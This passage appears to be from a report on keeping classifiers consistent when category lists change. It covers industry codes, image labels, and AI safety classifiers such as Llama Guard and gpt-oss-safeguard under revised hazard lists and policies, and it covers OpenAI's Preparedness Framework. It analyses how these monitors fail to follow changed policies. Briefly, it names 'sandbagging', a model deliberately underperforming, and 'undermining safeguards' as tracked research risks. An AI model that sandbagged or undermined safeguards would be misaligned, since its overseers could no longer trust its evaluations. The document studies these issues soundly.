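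The team then added to the training data copies of real descriptions with some words replaced by synonyms, descriptions written by a language model for each code, and the notes themselves. With about 2.5 million examples, accuracy rose to 69%. On a harder test that included questions from the public about which code to use, it rose from 41% to 53%. The improved model also started from word representations already trained on Spanish text, so the added examples may not account for the whole gain.

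Insee used language models to label real descriptions, so its main risk is wrong labels. Statistics Spain already had the labels and used models to generate descriptions for them, with the risk that the text is unlike anything a real business would write. The two offices' accuracy figures are not comparable because the tests used different descriptions and categories. Even so, an office without millions of old descriptions could follow the Spanish approach.

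### A research database that changed its codes and its training data together

The Dimensions database has a classifier that sorts its research publications, grants and patents by subject. The classifier used the 2008 version of Australia and New Zealand's Fields of Research codes, which their owners revised in 2020. *Recategorising research* (Porter, Hawizy and Hook, 2022) reports that the official crosswalk could move 80% of the old codes directly to new ones. The other 20% of codes were new, split or combined, and had no labelled examples.

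The team found a way to split old codes without a language model. It used an existing map of science that groups papers into clusters of related work. Using papers with detailed old codes, the team looked for clusters in which all the papers from a broader old code went to the same new code. It then assigned that new code to every other paper in the cluster with the same broader code. One old code could therefore lead to different new codes in different clusters. The method added 4.7 million papers to the training data.

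Here the cluster supplies the information that the old code lacks, as the business description does in France. The method assumes that the old code and the cluster together determine the new code. This is reasonable for narrow clusters but will fail where a cluster spans two of the new fields. None of the automatic methods worked for 42 of the broader codes, so the team wrote search terms for them by hand. The team left out research on indigenous peoples altogether because there were too few examples, although the revised codes had new categories for it.

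The old classifier also influenced the new one. The team used its existing classifications to filter out papers that seemed to have the wrong code, which Porter and colleagues acknowledge is circular. They set the filter to remove only clear outliers. The team had also given every field a similar number of training examples, so early versions of the new classifier assigned papers as if all fields were the same size and misclassified papers from the larger ones.

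Porter and colleagues report that the share of journal articles with at least one code rose from 77.5% to 80.7%, but they did not publish the accuracy of the new classifications. Like the share of injury codes assigned automatically, the share of articles with a code does not measure accuracy.

The results also show that a change is hard to interpret when a team revises its categories and improves its model at the same time. Only 54.4% of the papers that the old system classified as mathematics stayed there under the new one, while about 14% moved to engineering and 15% to physics. Porter and colleagues attribute much of this to the better training data, not to the new codes. A user who plotted the number of mathematics papers across the switch would see both effects combined. The team had built its larger training set in the 2008 codes before translating it, so it could have trained one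 more model on that version. Comparing that model with the old one would have shown the effect of the better data, and comparing it with the final one would have shown the effect of the revision.

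## Experiments in which a model's label set is changed

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a revision by keeping the same images or texts and changing only the labels. They also allow comparison with a model trained on fully relabelled data, which a statistics office can rarely afford.

### Label new images or relabel old ones

Lin and colleagues divide their experiment into two periods. In the first, a team labels N images under the old categories and trains a model. In the second, the categories become finer, and the team has the budget to label N images under them. It can relabel its old images, which leaves it with N images in total, or label N new ones and keep the old ones with their old labels. Among driving datasets, Mapillary's owners relabelled old images, while Argoverse's owners labelled new ones.

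| Dataset | Old categories | New categories | Images per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of everyday things) | 20 | 100 | 10,000 |
| iNaturalist (photographs of living things) | 123 orders | 810 species | 50,000 |
| Mapillary (street scenes) | 66 | 116 | 2,500 |

The CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist revisions are artificial and consist only of splits, while Mapillary's is real. For the first two, the score is the average of the accuracies for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. For Mapillary's street scenes, where the model labels every pixel, the score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the true label overlap divided by the area that either of them covers, averaged over the categories.

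The ideal for comparison is a model trained on all 2N images with new labels, which would cost twice as much.

Models trained from scratch on iNaturalist scored about the same with N new images (65.7%) as with N relabelled ones (65.8%). Starting from the first period's model raised the scores to 73.6% and 71.3%, still far below the ideal of 84.5%. The case for labelling new images therefore depends on how much the old labels can add.

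### Learning from a coarse label

The label "dog" on an old image does not give the breed, but every breed of dog implies "dog". After a split, the crosswalk is ambiguous from old to new and unambiguous from new to old. A model that predicts the new categories therefore also gives a probability for each old one:

P(old j | x) = Σ P(new k | x), summed over the children k of j.

This sum requires no proportions and no independence assumption, unlike the translation from old categories to new ones. For an old image labelled j, the training loss is −log P(old j | x). The technique is called learning with partial labels.

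Suppose a model gives an old image a probability of 0.3 for terrier, 0.2 for spaniel, 0.4 for Siamese cat and 0.1 for Persian cat, so its probability for "dog" is 0.5. If the old label is "dog", the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and training shifts probability from the cats to the dogs. The model has to learn the breeds from the new images.

The second technique is to guess the missing labels. A model trained on the new images guesses a breed for each old image, and the guesses become extra training labels. In the example, the best guess is Siamese, which contradicts the known label "dog". One option, filtering, discards the guess. Another, conditioning, sets the probability of everything outside the known parent to zero and rescales the rest. If q(k) is the guessed probability of category k, then for each child k of j

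q′(k) = q(k) / Σ q(m), summed over the children m of j.

This gives 0.6 for terrier and 0.4 for spaniel, so the new guess is terrier. Insee similarly restricted the language models it used for its crosswalk.

Here are the best results that Lin and colleagues got by combining partial labels with filtered or conditioned guesses:

| Dataset and images per period | New images only | With old images and labels | Ideal | Share of the gap closed |
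|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 1,000 | 33.5 | 38.9 | 42.3 | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 84% |
| iNaturalist, 50,000 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 98% |
| Mapillary, 2,500 | 30.4 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 76% |
| Mapillary, 9,000 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 96% |

On iNaturalist, partial labels alone reached 83.6%, so they account for most of the gain. On the smaller Mapillary set, partial labels with unfiltered guesses did better still, closing 94% of the gap. Lin and colleagues call their methods near-optimal, which is fair for the larger datasets, but with 1,000 new CIFAR images, or ten per category, more than a third of the gap remains. A method can also beat the ideal model, because that model doesn't use the hierarchy. In a longer experiment with four levels of iNaturalist categories, the best method scored 85.3% and the ideal model 84.6%.

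### When relabelling may be better

Lin and colleagues conclude that one should always label new data. On these datasets, the advice holds provided that the team also trains on the old labels. With 9,000 Mapillary images, relabelling scored 35.0 and labelling new images scored 34.1, though each figure comes from a single training run. Adding the old images and labels reversed the order, and labelling new images scored 36.1.

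It also assumes that a new label and a relabelling cost the same. Lin and colleagues defend this by noting that dataset owners usually relabel from scratch to avoid copying old mistakes. But relabelling may be much cheaper if annotators can choose from a short list of successors. If it cost half as much, the same budget would relabel 2N old images and pay for the ideal. This would gain almost nothing on iNaturalist but could gain up to 3.4 points on the smallest CIFAR dataset, though probably less, because a team with 2N old images could also use all the old labels as partial labels.

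The experiments don't account for how long it takes to collect new data. A fleet of cars records new streets every day, but a hospital may wait years for enough cases of a rare disease. The US injury coder was still recovering two years after its categories were revised, even with more than 200,000 new cases a year.

Relabelling also produces dual-coded cases, meaning images labelled in both versions, and even these experiments needed some. Mapillary publishes no crosswalk, so Lin and colleagues matched each new category to a parent, the old category that covered most of its pixels. They then excluded the roughly 0.3% of pixels whose old label contradicted that parent. Both steps used dual-coded images. A team that labelled only new images would need a published crosswalk or a small relabelled sample.

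### Merges, moves and redefinitions

A complete merge is easy to handle, because the team can replace the old labels with the new one. A new category is harder to handle when it takes only some of the cases from each of several old categories. In Mapillary, for example, a new category can combine children with police officers. The sum in the partial-label formula requires each new category to have a single old category as its parent. Choosing the most common parent meets this requirement, but some old labels then train the model towards a wrong answer.

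A simpler method avoids the problem by giving the model a separate set of outputs for each of the two versions, while both sets share what the model learns about images. On Mapillary with 9,000 images, this method scored 35.4, compared with 35.0 for partial labels alone. It needs no crosswalk, so it is a reasonable first choice for a messy revision.

Moving records from one category to another does more damage to both of Lin and colleagues' techniques. Suppose some records move from A to B, but the team still treats the old A as the parent of only the new A. For the moved records, the partial-label loss rewards the obsolete answer, and filtering discards the correct guess. Redefining a category has the same effect.

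One solution is to divide the categories into smaller pieces. *Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (2021) does this to train one model on several street-scene datasets, such as one whose "truck" overlaps with another's "car". It writes each dataset's categories as unions of finer, universal ones. The same idea would work for a move from A to B. The pieces are the cases that stay in A, those that move and those that were always in B. The old A is the sum of the first two, and the new B is the sum of the last two. Because the three probabilities add up to one,

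P(moved | x) = P(old A | x) + P(new B | x) − 1.

A model can therefore learn to recognise the moved cases from a mixture of old and new records, even if no record has both labels, but only if the input contains the fact that determines whether a case moves.

### Updating a model without its old data

Sometimes an organisation has had to delete its training data and has only the old model. *CLEO* (Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for models that label every pixel of an image. The usual approach is distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs while it learns the new labels. These aims conflict when a category has been split. The old model labels a bicycle "vehicle", so ordinary distillation penalises the new model for correctly answering "bicycle".

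Their method, MoOn, adds up the new model's probabilities for what remains of the old category and for everything split off from it:

P̂(vehicle | x) = P_new(vehicle | x) + Σ P_new(k | x), summed over the categories k split off from "vehicle".

It then compares this sum, the same one used for partial labels, with the old model's probability for "vehicle" instead of a human label.

On Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, the researchers split seven categories into 19 over five steps. MoOn reached an mIoU of 39.3, compared with 28.9 for the best earlier method and 55.6 for training on all the categories at once. The score for motorcycles, which are rare and were introduced last, was zero.

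On Mapillary, MoOn scored 21.4 when all the new categories were added together, close to the 25.5 from training on everything at once, but only 6.5 when they were added in ten steps. An earlier method, MiB, did almost as well both times. A team without its old data may therefore get better results by collecting several small revisions and applying them together.

Muralidhara and colleagues leave merges to future work, but note that software can simply combine the predictions for the merged categories afterwards.

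Labels also do not always arrive in order from coarse to fine. In the experiments that Wang, Twardowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Online Continual Learning with Dynamic Label Hierarchies*, a model might see an image labelled "Siamese cat", then one labelled "plant", then one labelled "feline". They tested five training losses designed for hierarchies, and none was consistently better than the ordinary loss. They attribute this to new categories in the middle of the hierarchy, which suddenly change the distances between existing ones, so the model's training target keeps changing.

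### Asking a person what changed

Bontempelli and colleagues test moving whole categories. In their running example, a phone assistant predicts whom its user, Ann, is with. Ann gets a promotion and her boss, Dave, becomes her subordinate, so the assistant has to move "Dave" from one parent category to another.

Data alone are often not enough to identify such a change. When Ann travels for work, "sleeping" and "alone" start to occur together, and a program could wrongly conclude that one category now belongs under the other. Ann knows what happened, so the program TRCKD lets her correct the hierarchy. It compares a window of recent examples for each category with an older window and, if the difference is large enough, highlights the affected categories for her to review.

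TRCKD classifies a new case by comparing it with the most similar recent examples. It can therefore reclassify Dave without retraining, by moving his examples from "boss" to "subordinate".

In simulations with four changes in a row, TRCKD's F1 score was up to 10 points higher than its competitors' on artificial data and up to 5 points higher on handwritten characters. In simpler runs, each with one kind of change, it asked the user an average of 1.54 questions. The simulated user always answered correctly, which real users would not. On the handwritten characters, TRCKD sometimes failed to notice a change and so never asked about it. For an official revision, a user can answer the question from the published notes before any data arrive.

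### Describing the change to the model

Roychowdhury and colleagues add a description of the change to the classifier's input. For each search and product, the old model first predicts a label under the old guidelines. If it predicts "irrelevant", the program writes four phrases, such as "changed from irrelevant to substitute match" and "remained irrelevant match". A second model, which starts from the old one, estimates how likely each phrase is to be true of the pair, and the program picks the most likely one.

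The table gives F1 scores, averaged over the four labels, on pairs labelled under the new guidelines:

| Newly labelled pairs used for training | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | All (about 44,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Ordinary retraining of the old model | 24.5 | 27.2 | 35.7 | 41.9 |
| New label names only | 25.0 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| Phrases describing the change | 31.2 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 44.0 |

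The phrases helped most when labels were scarce, but with 100 or fewer new labels, Amazon would still have done better to keep the old model unchanged. When the team replaced the label names in the phrases with "cat", "lion", "zebra" and "dog", performance fell sharply in the small experiments but recovered with more data. The meaning of the label names therefore matters mainly when the model has few examples.

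In production, the new guidelines lowered the old model's F1 by 8.1 points. After people relabelled a quarter of the old pairs, ordinary retraining recovered about half the loss, while the phrases raised the score to 1.6 points above its original level. The model has to run once for each possible label, which takes little compute for four labels but would mean 747 runs per business for the French industry codes.

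### Rewriting the definition itself

Amazon's phrases contain the old and new labels but not the new rule. Vision-language models such as CLIP can use the rule directly because they compare an image with a written description of each category. A team can therefore change the classifier by rewriting the descriptions. *Cross-Domain Semantic Segmentation on Inconsistent Taxonomy using VLMs* (2024) uses such models to handle added and split categories.

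Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, also test merges and redefinitions. Every image in their benchmark has a fixed, detailed annotation, and each version of the rules turns it into a label. The researchers therefore know exactly which images a revision affects. Apart from the first two rows, the methods in this table used four newly labelled images for each changed category:

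| Accuracy under the new rules | Split | Merge | Changed boundary | Partial redefinition | New category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 65.2% | 69.1% | 61.0% | 63.1% | 58.5% |
| New descriptions only | 74.6% | 76.8% | 70.5% | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Retraining the whole model | 82.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| SemReWrite | 88.7% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

Merges were the easiest change for every method. New descriptions alone recovered only part of the loss, and the model still gave the obsolete answer on 29.7% of affected images.

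Retraining lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 80.1% on images that the revision had not affected. With more examples of the changed categories, this accuracy fell further, to 74.2% at sixteen examples per category. Mixing in old examples kept it at 91.0%, but the model gave more obsolete answers. SemReWrite, the researchers' own method, estimates how likely the revision is to affect each image and uses that estimate to adjust the model's internal representation of the image. It scored 88.9% on affected images and 93.4% on unaffected ones.

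The exact percentages may be unreliable, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than their scores. The old model scored 51.6% on affected images, but the right answer had by definition changed for all of them, so an accurate old model should have got nearly all of them wrong. SemReWrite's average accuracy over the five kinds of change, 87.9%, is also lower than both its accuracy on affected images and its accuracy on unaffected images, which is impossible if the figures describe the same tests.

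When a large language model labels texts using a written definition, adding a single clause to the definition can change its answer. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) compares a definition of assassination with a stricter one that also requires the target to have died. In one example, three models all included a text under the first definition and excluded it under the second, citing the extra clause. However, the models were not fully consistent. Every text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one, but when a model included a text under the stricter definition, it included the same text under the looser one only 90.4% to 95.5% of the time.

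Models follow a definition less reliably when it conflicts with the name of its category. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the definitions in three sets of rules for coding political texts, so that "rally", for example, might be paired with the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of US protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the new definitions in 10.8% of cases and kept to the original meanings in 55.8%. Training two small models on the original labels raised their agreement with the original meanings by 5 to 29 points, depending on the model and dataset.

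*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) concludes, more favourably, that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive. Part of its evidence is that performance drops when the definitions are swapped, but this can also happen because the models are confused. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, about a third of the answers on protests matched neither the old meaning nor the new one.

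Shuffling definitions is a much larger change than a normal redefinition, which usually moves a boundary and leaves most cases where they were. The result still suggests a risk for a team that keeps a familiar category name but changes its rule, especially if it has trained its model on the old labels. In the shuffling experiment, models followed the new definitions much more often when they were given examples labelled under them, so a team that rewrites a definition should also relabel the examples in its prompt.

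## AI safety classifiers and risk ratings when the hazard list changes

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, a safety classifier, to screen users' messages and the chatbot's answers. The classifier checks each message against a list of hazards, such as violence or self-harm. The company can block flagged messages and count them by category to see which kinds of misuse are growing. A new hazard list changes those counts. Developers also rate whole models against lists of dangerous capabilities, and they revise those lists too.

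### How Llama Guard screens a conversation

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that Meta built from a 7-billion-parameter language model. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, a numbered list of hazards with descriptions, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The classifier answers "safe" or "unsafe", and an "unsafe" answer includes the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier labels the question safe but the reply unsafe under category 3, criminal planning.

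The probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score. With a threshold t, the company flags a message if

P(unsafe | hazard list, conversation) > t.

The hazard list is part of the model's input as well as the set of labels it predicts. Inan and colleagues varied the list during training so that the model would learn to use it. They removed random categories that an example did not violate. In other cases they removed every category the example violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers, so a log entry that records only "category 3" can't be interpreted without the list in use at the time.

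### From six hazards to fourteen

The 2023 list had six categories. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* has 14, aligned with a list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons. *Llama-Guard-3-1B*, a smaller model of the same version, has 13. According to *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the extra category is Code Interpreter Abuse, which Meta added to the MLCommons list. Llama Guard 4 keeps all 14 categories but applies Code Interpreter Abuse only to text.

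The crosswalk below compares the 2023 definitions with the names of the later categories. It is a reconstruction, and Meta's annotators might place some cases differently.

| 2023 category | Likely later categories | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | S1 Violent Crimes, S10 Hate, some of S3 Sex-Related Crimes | Split |
| Sexual Content | S12 Sexual Content, S4 Child Sexual Exploitation, some of S3 | Split; one part keeps the old name |
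| Guns & Illegal Weapons | S9 Indiscriminate Weapons, S2 Non-Violent Crimes | Split; guns move to a general category |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | S2 Non-Violent Crimes | Merge |
| Criminal Planning | S1 Violent Crimes, S2 Non-Violent Crimes | Split, and merged with parts of other categories |
| Suicide & Self Harm | S11 Suicide & Self-Harm | One-to-one, if the rule is the same |
| None | S5 Defamation, S6 Specialized Advice, S7 Privacy, S8 Intellectual Property, S13 Elections, S14 Code Interpreter Abuse | Additions |

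The 2023 weapons category covered guns as well as explosives and chemical and biological weapons. The newer category, "Indiscriminate Weapons", fits a chemical weapon but not a handgun, so illegal gun sales probably now count as non-violent crimes. Sexual Content kept its name but became narrower, as "sidewalk" did in the Mapillary street images. It no longer covers encouraging someone who might be underage to take part in sex acts, which the 2023 definition included.

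Criminal Planning was a residual category in 2023. It applied only to messages that fitted no other category, so the number of messages in it depended on what else was on the list. If the drugs category had been removed, for example, messages about drug crimes would have moved into Criminal Planning, even with its description unchanged.

### Which counts are comparable

Totals of unsafe messages are not comparable between the 2023 version and the later ones. A defamatory message could be rated safe under the first list and unsafe under the newer ones, so the total would rise with no change in what people wrote.

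Self-harm is the best candidate for a direct comparison because only one category in the later list replaces it, but the rules for what counts as unsafe need to be compared first. In 2023, if a user expressed an intent to harm themselves, any reply without links to health resources counted as unsafe, even a supportive one. If a later description omits this requirement, the count of unsafe replies will fall even though the chatbot's answers haven't changed.

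For the other five categories, an analyst could combine categories on both sides until no cases cross the boundary between groups, as the study of veterans' diagnoses did with the official translation tables. Here that puts all five old categories in one group. Violent Crimes includes cases from Violence & Hate and Criminal Planning, Non-Violent Crimes includes cases from Criminal Planning and the drug and gun categories, and Sex-Related Crimes includes cases from Sexual Content and Violence & Hate. The crosswalk therefore supports only two continuous series, one for self-harm and one for everything else on the 2023 list.

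Adding up category counts can also mislead, because one message can violate several categories. Suppose 100 messages threaten violence against an ethnic group. Each counts once under Violence & Hate in the earlier list but can count under both Violent Crimes and Hate in the later one, so the sum could reach 200. To avoid double counting, the analyst has to count messages with at least one of the relevant categories, which requires records of individual messages, not just monthly totals.

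The codes S1 to S13 stand for the same hazards in Llama Guard 3 8B and Llama Guard 4, so counts for those codes are easier to compare. But the models differ, and a change in accuracy would look the same on a chart as a change in users' behaviour. Meta's names for the categories also vary. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has "Sex Crimes" and "Child Exploitation" where the Llama Guard 4 card has "Sex-Related Crimes" and "Child Sexual Exploitation". A program that matched categories by name would wrongly treat these as two retired categories and two new ones.

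The same instructions let developers put their own description of each category in the prompt. A company that does this redefines the categories without changing their codes or names, or the model version.

To measure the effect of a new hazard list properly, a company would need people to label a sample of messages under both the old list and the new one. Running both versions of Llama Guard on the sample would be cheaper, but the models' mistakes would add error to the comparison.

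### The 2023 tests of switching lists

Inan and colleagues tested how well the original model could adapt to a different list. They used 1,680 prompts labelled under the categories of OpenAI's moderation tool. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard with its own list | 0.837 |
| Llama Guard with OpenAI's categories in the prompt | 0.847 |
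| The same, with descriptions and two to four examples per category | 0.872 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.856 |

They concluded that adapting the model through its prompt was effective and took few resources. But the new categories alone raised its score by only 0.01, from 0.837. The two lists evidently agree on most messages, so the test could hardly show whether the model was using the new one. It also measured only the choice between safe and unsafe. Scores were lower when the model had to pick out a particular OpenAI category, partly because the model's own list did not separate hate from violence.

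Further training also adapted Llama Guard to ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with its own definition of toxicity. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. Labels made under one hazard list therefore helped the model learn another, as the old image labels did in the experiments with split categories.

### Classifiers that read a policy

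Developers have since trained classifiers on many different lists, so that a company can change its policy by editing text. The game platform Roblox trained its classifier on more than 384,000 instructions with varying categories, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). In *DynaGuard* (2025), Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues trained models to apply rules that users write.

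In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that reason through a supplied policy before labeling a message. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to label each message correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of messages and the smaller on 43.6%. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, succeeded on 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking succeeded on 43.2%.

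These figures look worse than they are. If a model is right with probability a under each of k policies, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. With five policies, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% for each. (OpenAI does not give the number of policies, so this is only an illustration.)

OpenAI also tested both models on prompts it had labelled in 2022, and each had an F1 score of 82.9%. Its policies had changed since then, so it adapted one policy for the test, presumably to match the old labels. Adapting the policy avoids relabelling the old prompts, but the score measures how well the models apply the adapted policy, which may differ from the one in force.

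OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for subtle risks and for developers who have too few examples to train a classifier. OpenAI found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Models that apply a written policy are also slow, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. If a company with this setup adds a hazard that the small classifier never learned to recognise, many of the relevant messages may never reach the model that applies the new policy.

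### Do the models follow the text?

Safety classifiers partly follow a revised hazard list, and the extent varies greatly between models. Accuracy under a new policy is weak evidence of this by itself, because most safety policies forbid much the same things. *PolicyMem* (2026) trained a classifier on four hazard lists and tested it on a fifth, after removing all of the fifth list's rules from its memory. Its average AUC fell only from 0.958 to 0.930. The classifier had no rules from the new list to follow, so it must have recognised the harms from the other four. That ability helps when a new list covers familiar hazards under other names, but not when a revision permits something that used to be forbidden or forbids something harmless.

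A classifier trained on a fixed hazard list can miss violations of rules about harmless things. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that DynaBench, the test set published with DynaGuard, includes rules such as a ban on emojis. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3Guard, which was trained on a fixed list, caught only about 2% of the violations in DynaBench. DynaGuard's larger model caught 69%.

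Even the classifiers built for custom rules did best on the kind of rules they had trained on. DynaGuard's larger model was right on 80.1% of DynaBench but 64.1% of the test set that Feng and colleagues built from records of AI agents at work. Their own 4-billion-parameter model was right on 71.8% of DynaBench and 89.3% of their test set.

A stricter test keeps the content the same and changes only the policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, did this with images. A nude image might be acceptable under a policy for medical education and forbidden under one for families. They counted how often a model gave the right answer under both policies for the same image:

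| Model | Single answers correct | Both answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |

Random guessing would get both answers right a quarter of the time. A model that ignored the policy would give the same answer twice, so half of its answers would be correct but it would never get both right. Llama Guard 4's results almost exactly match those of such a model.

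Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard and trained it on pairs of this kind. It got both answers right 70.4% of the time on policies held out of its training, so it had learned more than a set of particular policies. Its accuracy on single answers was 69.9% on the held-out policies, compared with 86.3% on familiar ones. Ant Group's *SingGuard* (2026) reports a smaller gain from similar training. Its accuracy under changed rules was 74%, compared with 65% for a general model of the same size.

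Training a classifier on a single policy can make it fail under others. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and applied them to the same images. A model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy, under which every image was safe, scored zero under the other four. Piao and colleagues conclude that existing classifiers cannot generalise across policies, but the permissive policy is an extreme case because its training data contained only one answer. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the score under that policy from 70 to 84 and changed the scores under the others by no more than 7 points in either direction.

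### Removing one rule, or changing the order

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested text classifiers by deleting from the policy only the rule that a message violated, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. The general model Qwen3-4B gave the new verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard's larger model did so in 36%.

Li and colleagues infer that DynaGuard's specialised training damaged its ability to reason about policies, but their other results complicate this. When they removed the whole policy, all three models flagged very little, so DynaGuard was not just applying a fixed list from memory. When only part of the policy was removed, it may have attached the violation to one of the remaining rules, which could be correct where two rules overlapped. Qwen3-4B also had a low F1 score with the complete policy, 26.9 compared with DynaGuard's 56.6,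 so part of its apparent success may come from a tendency to answer "safe".

Reordering the rules without changing their content lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%, though some of its individual verdicts changed. Inserting a new hazard in the middle of a list could therefore shift a monitor's counts for hazards whose descriptions had not changed.

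### Exceptions and unfamiliar terms

Real policies have exceptions, and revisions often add more. Zhang and colleagues paired each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The rules in the simplest policy were independent of each other. Another policy added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote everything in the terms of an invented framework, so that a model could not rely on familiar hazard names. To succeed, a model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation violated:

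| Exact answers | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Part of the fall in exact answers from 54.0% to 12.9% comes from the length of the policies, which averaged 16 rules in the simplest version and 33 in the hardest. Each additional rule is another chance to get the exact answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report how far the predicted and correct sets of rules differed, and from those figures GPT-5.5 seems to have misjudged about 4% of the rules in the simplest policies and 6% to 9% in the hardest. Accuracy on individual rules therefore also declined, but by much less than the share of exact answers.

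The last two rows of the table suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard can apply most of the rules but cannot keep track of all of them together. On policies with exceptions, its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised for it. Judging the rules separately would take around 30 runs per conversation, which is a lot for a model that is already slow.

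The invented framework is harder than most real revisions, which keep most of the vocabulary. It is a fair test of whether a model uses the definitions it receives, and the models of mid-2026 did so imperfectly.

### When a developer changes its own risk ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, introduced in late 2023, lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and ties each rating to rules about release. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, changed both the list of risks and the levels used to rate them.

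OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). It also introduced "Research Categories" for risks that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* includes nuclear and radiological risks, long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, in this second group. OpenAI was still developing ways to evaluate these risks.

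OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the old threshold for a critical rating, which was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. The persuasion ratings end with this revision, so a later model without one is not necessarily less persuasive.

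The levels are harder to compare because "high" changed its meaning. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Version 2 keeps two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them to capability. A model with High capability can be released once it has adequate safeguards.

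| First version | Version 2 | Effect on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | No level of its own | A rise to medium no longer shows |
| High, after safeguards | High capability | Used to bar release; now requires safeguards |
| Persuasion rating | None | The series ends |
| None | Research Categories | No earlier ratings under these headings |

A model rated High under version 2 and then released might have been rated "high" before safeguards and "medium" after them under version 1. Treating version 2's High as equivalent to version 1's "high" after safeguards would suggest that OpenAI had begun to release models it would once have held back, but the ratings alone are not enough evidence for that. Version 1's rating before safeguards is the closer match to version 2's rating, but only if the threshold for each risk stayed the same. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*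 expresses moderate concern about the new thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

A chart of the number of risks rated medium or above for each new model would drop in April 2025 even if no model had become safer. Rating models under both versions of the hazard list would take little work, because a developer releases only a few major models a year. Those ratings would be too few for a comparability ratio, so the developer would publish a table for each model instead. OpenAI could also extend the old persuasion series by running the same tests on new models and publishing the results, even though no threshold depends on them any more.

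## How to detect a revision in a running system

OpenAI published and dated its new framework, so nobody needed a statistical test to discover it. Most of the revisions described so far were also public, but in some cases the first sign was an unusual number.

| Revision | What gave it away | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths move to ICD-10, 1999 | Advance notice, then double coding | Matching the names of codes |
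| Pregnancy checkbox, 2003–2017 | A jump in each state when its form changed | The national rate, which rose gradually |
| First COVID-19 case definitions in China, 2020 | Steps in the case counts | Official notices, which came out later |
| US hospital codes, October 2015 | New codes from one day to the next | Totals for broad chapters |
| Psychosis diagnoses, October 2015 | A sudden fall in one category | The official translation tables |
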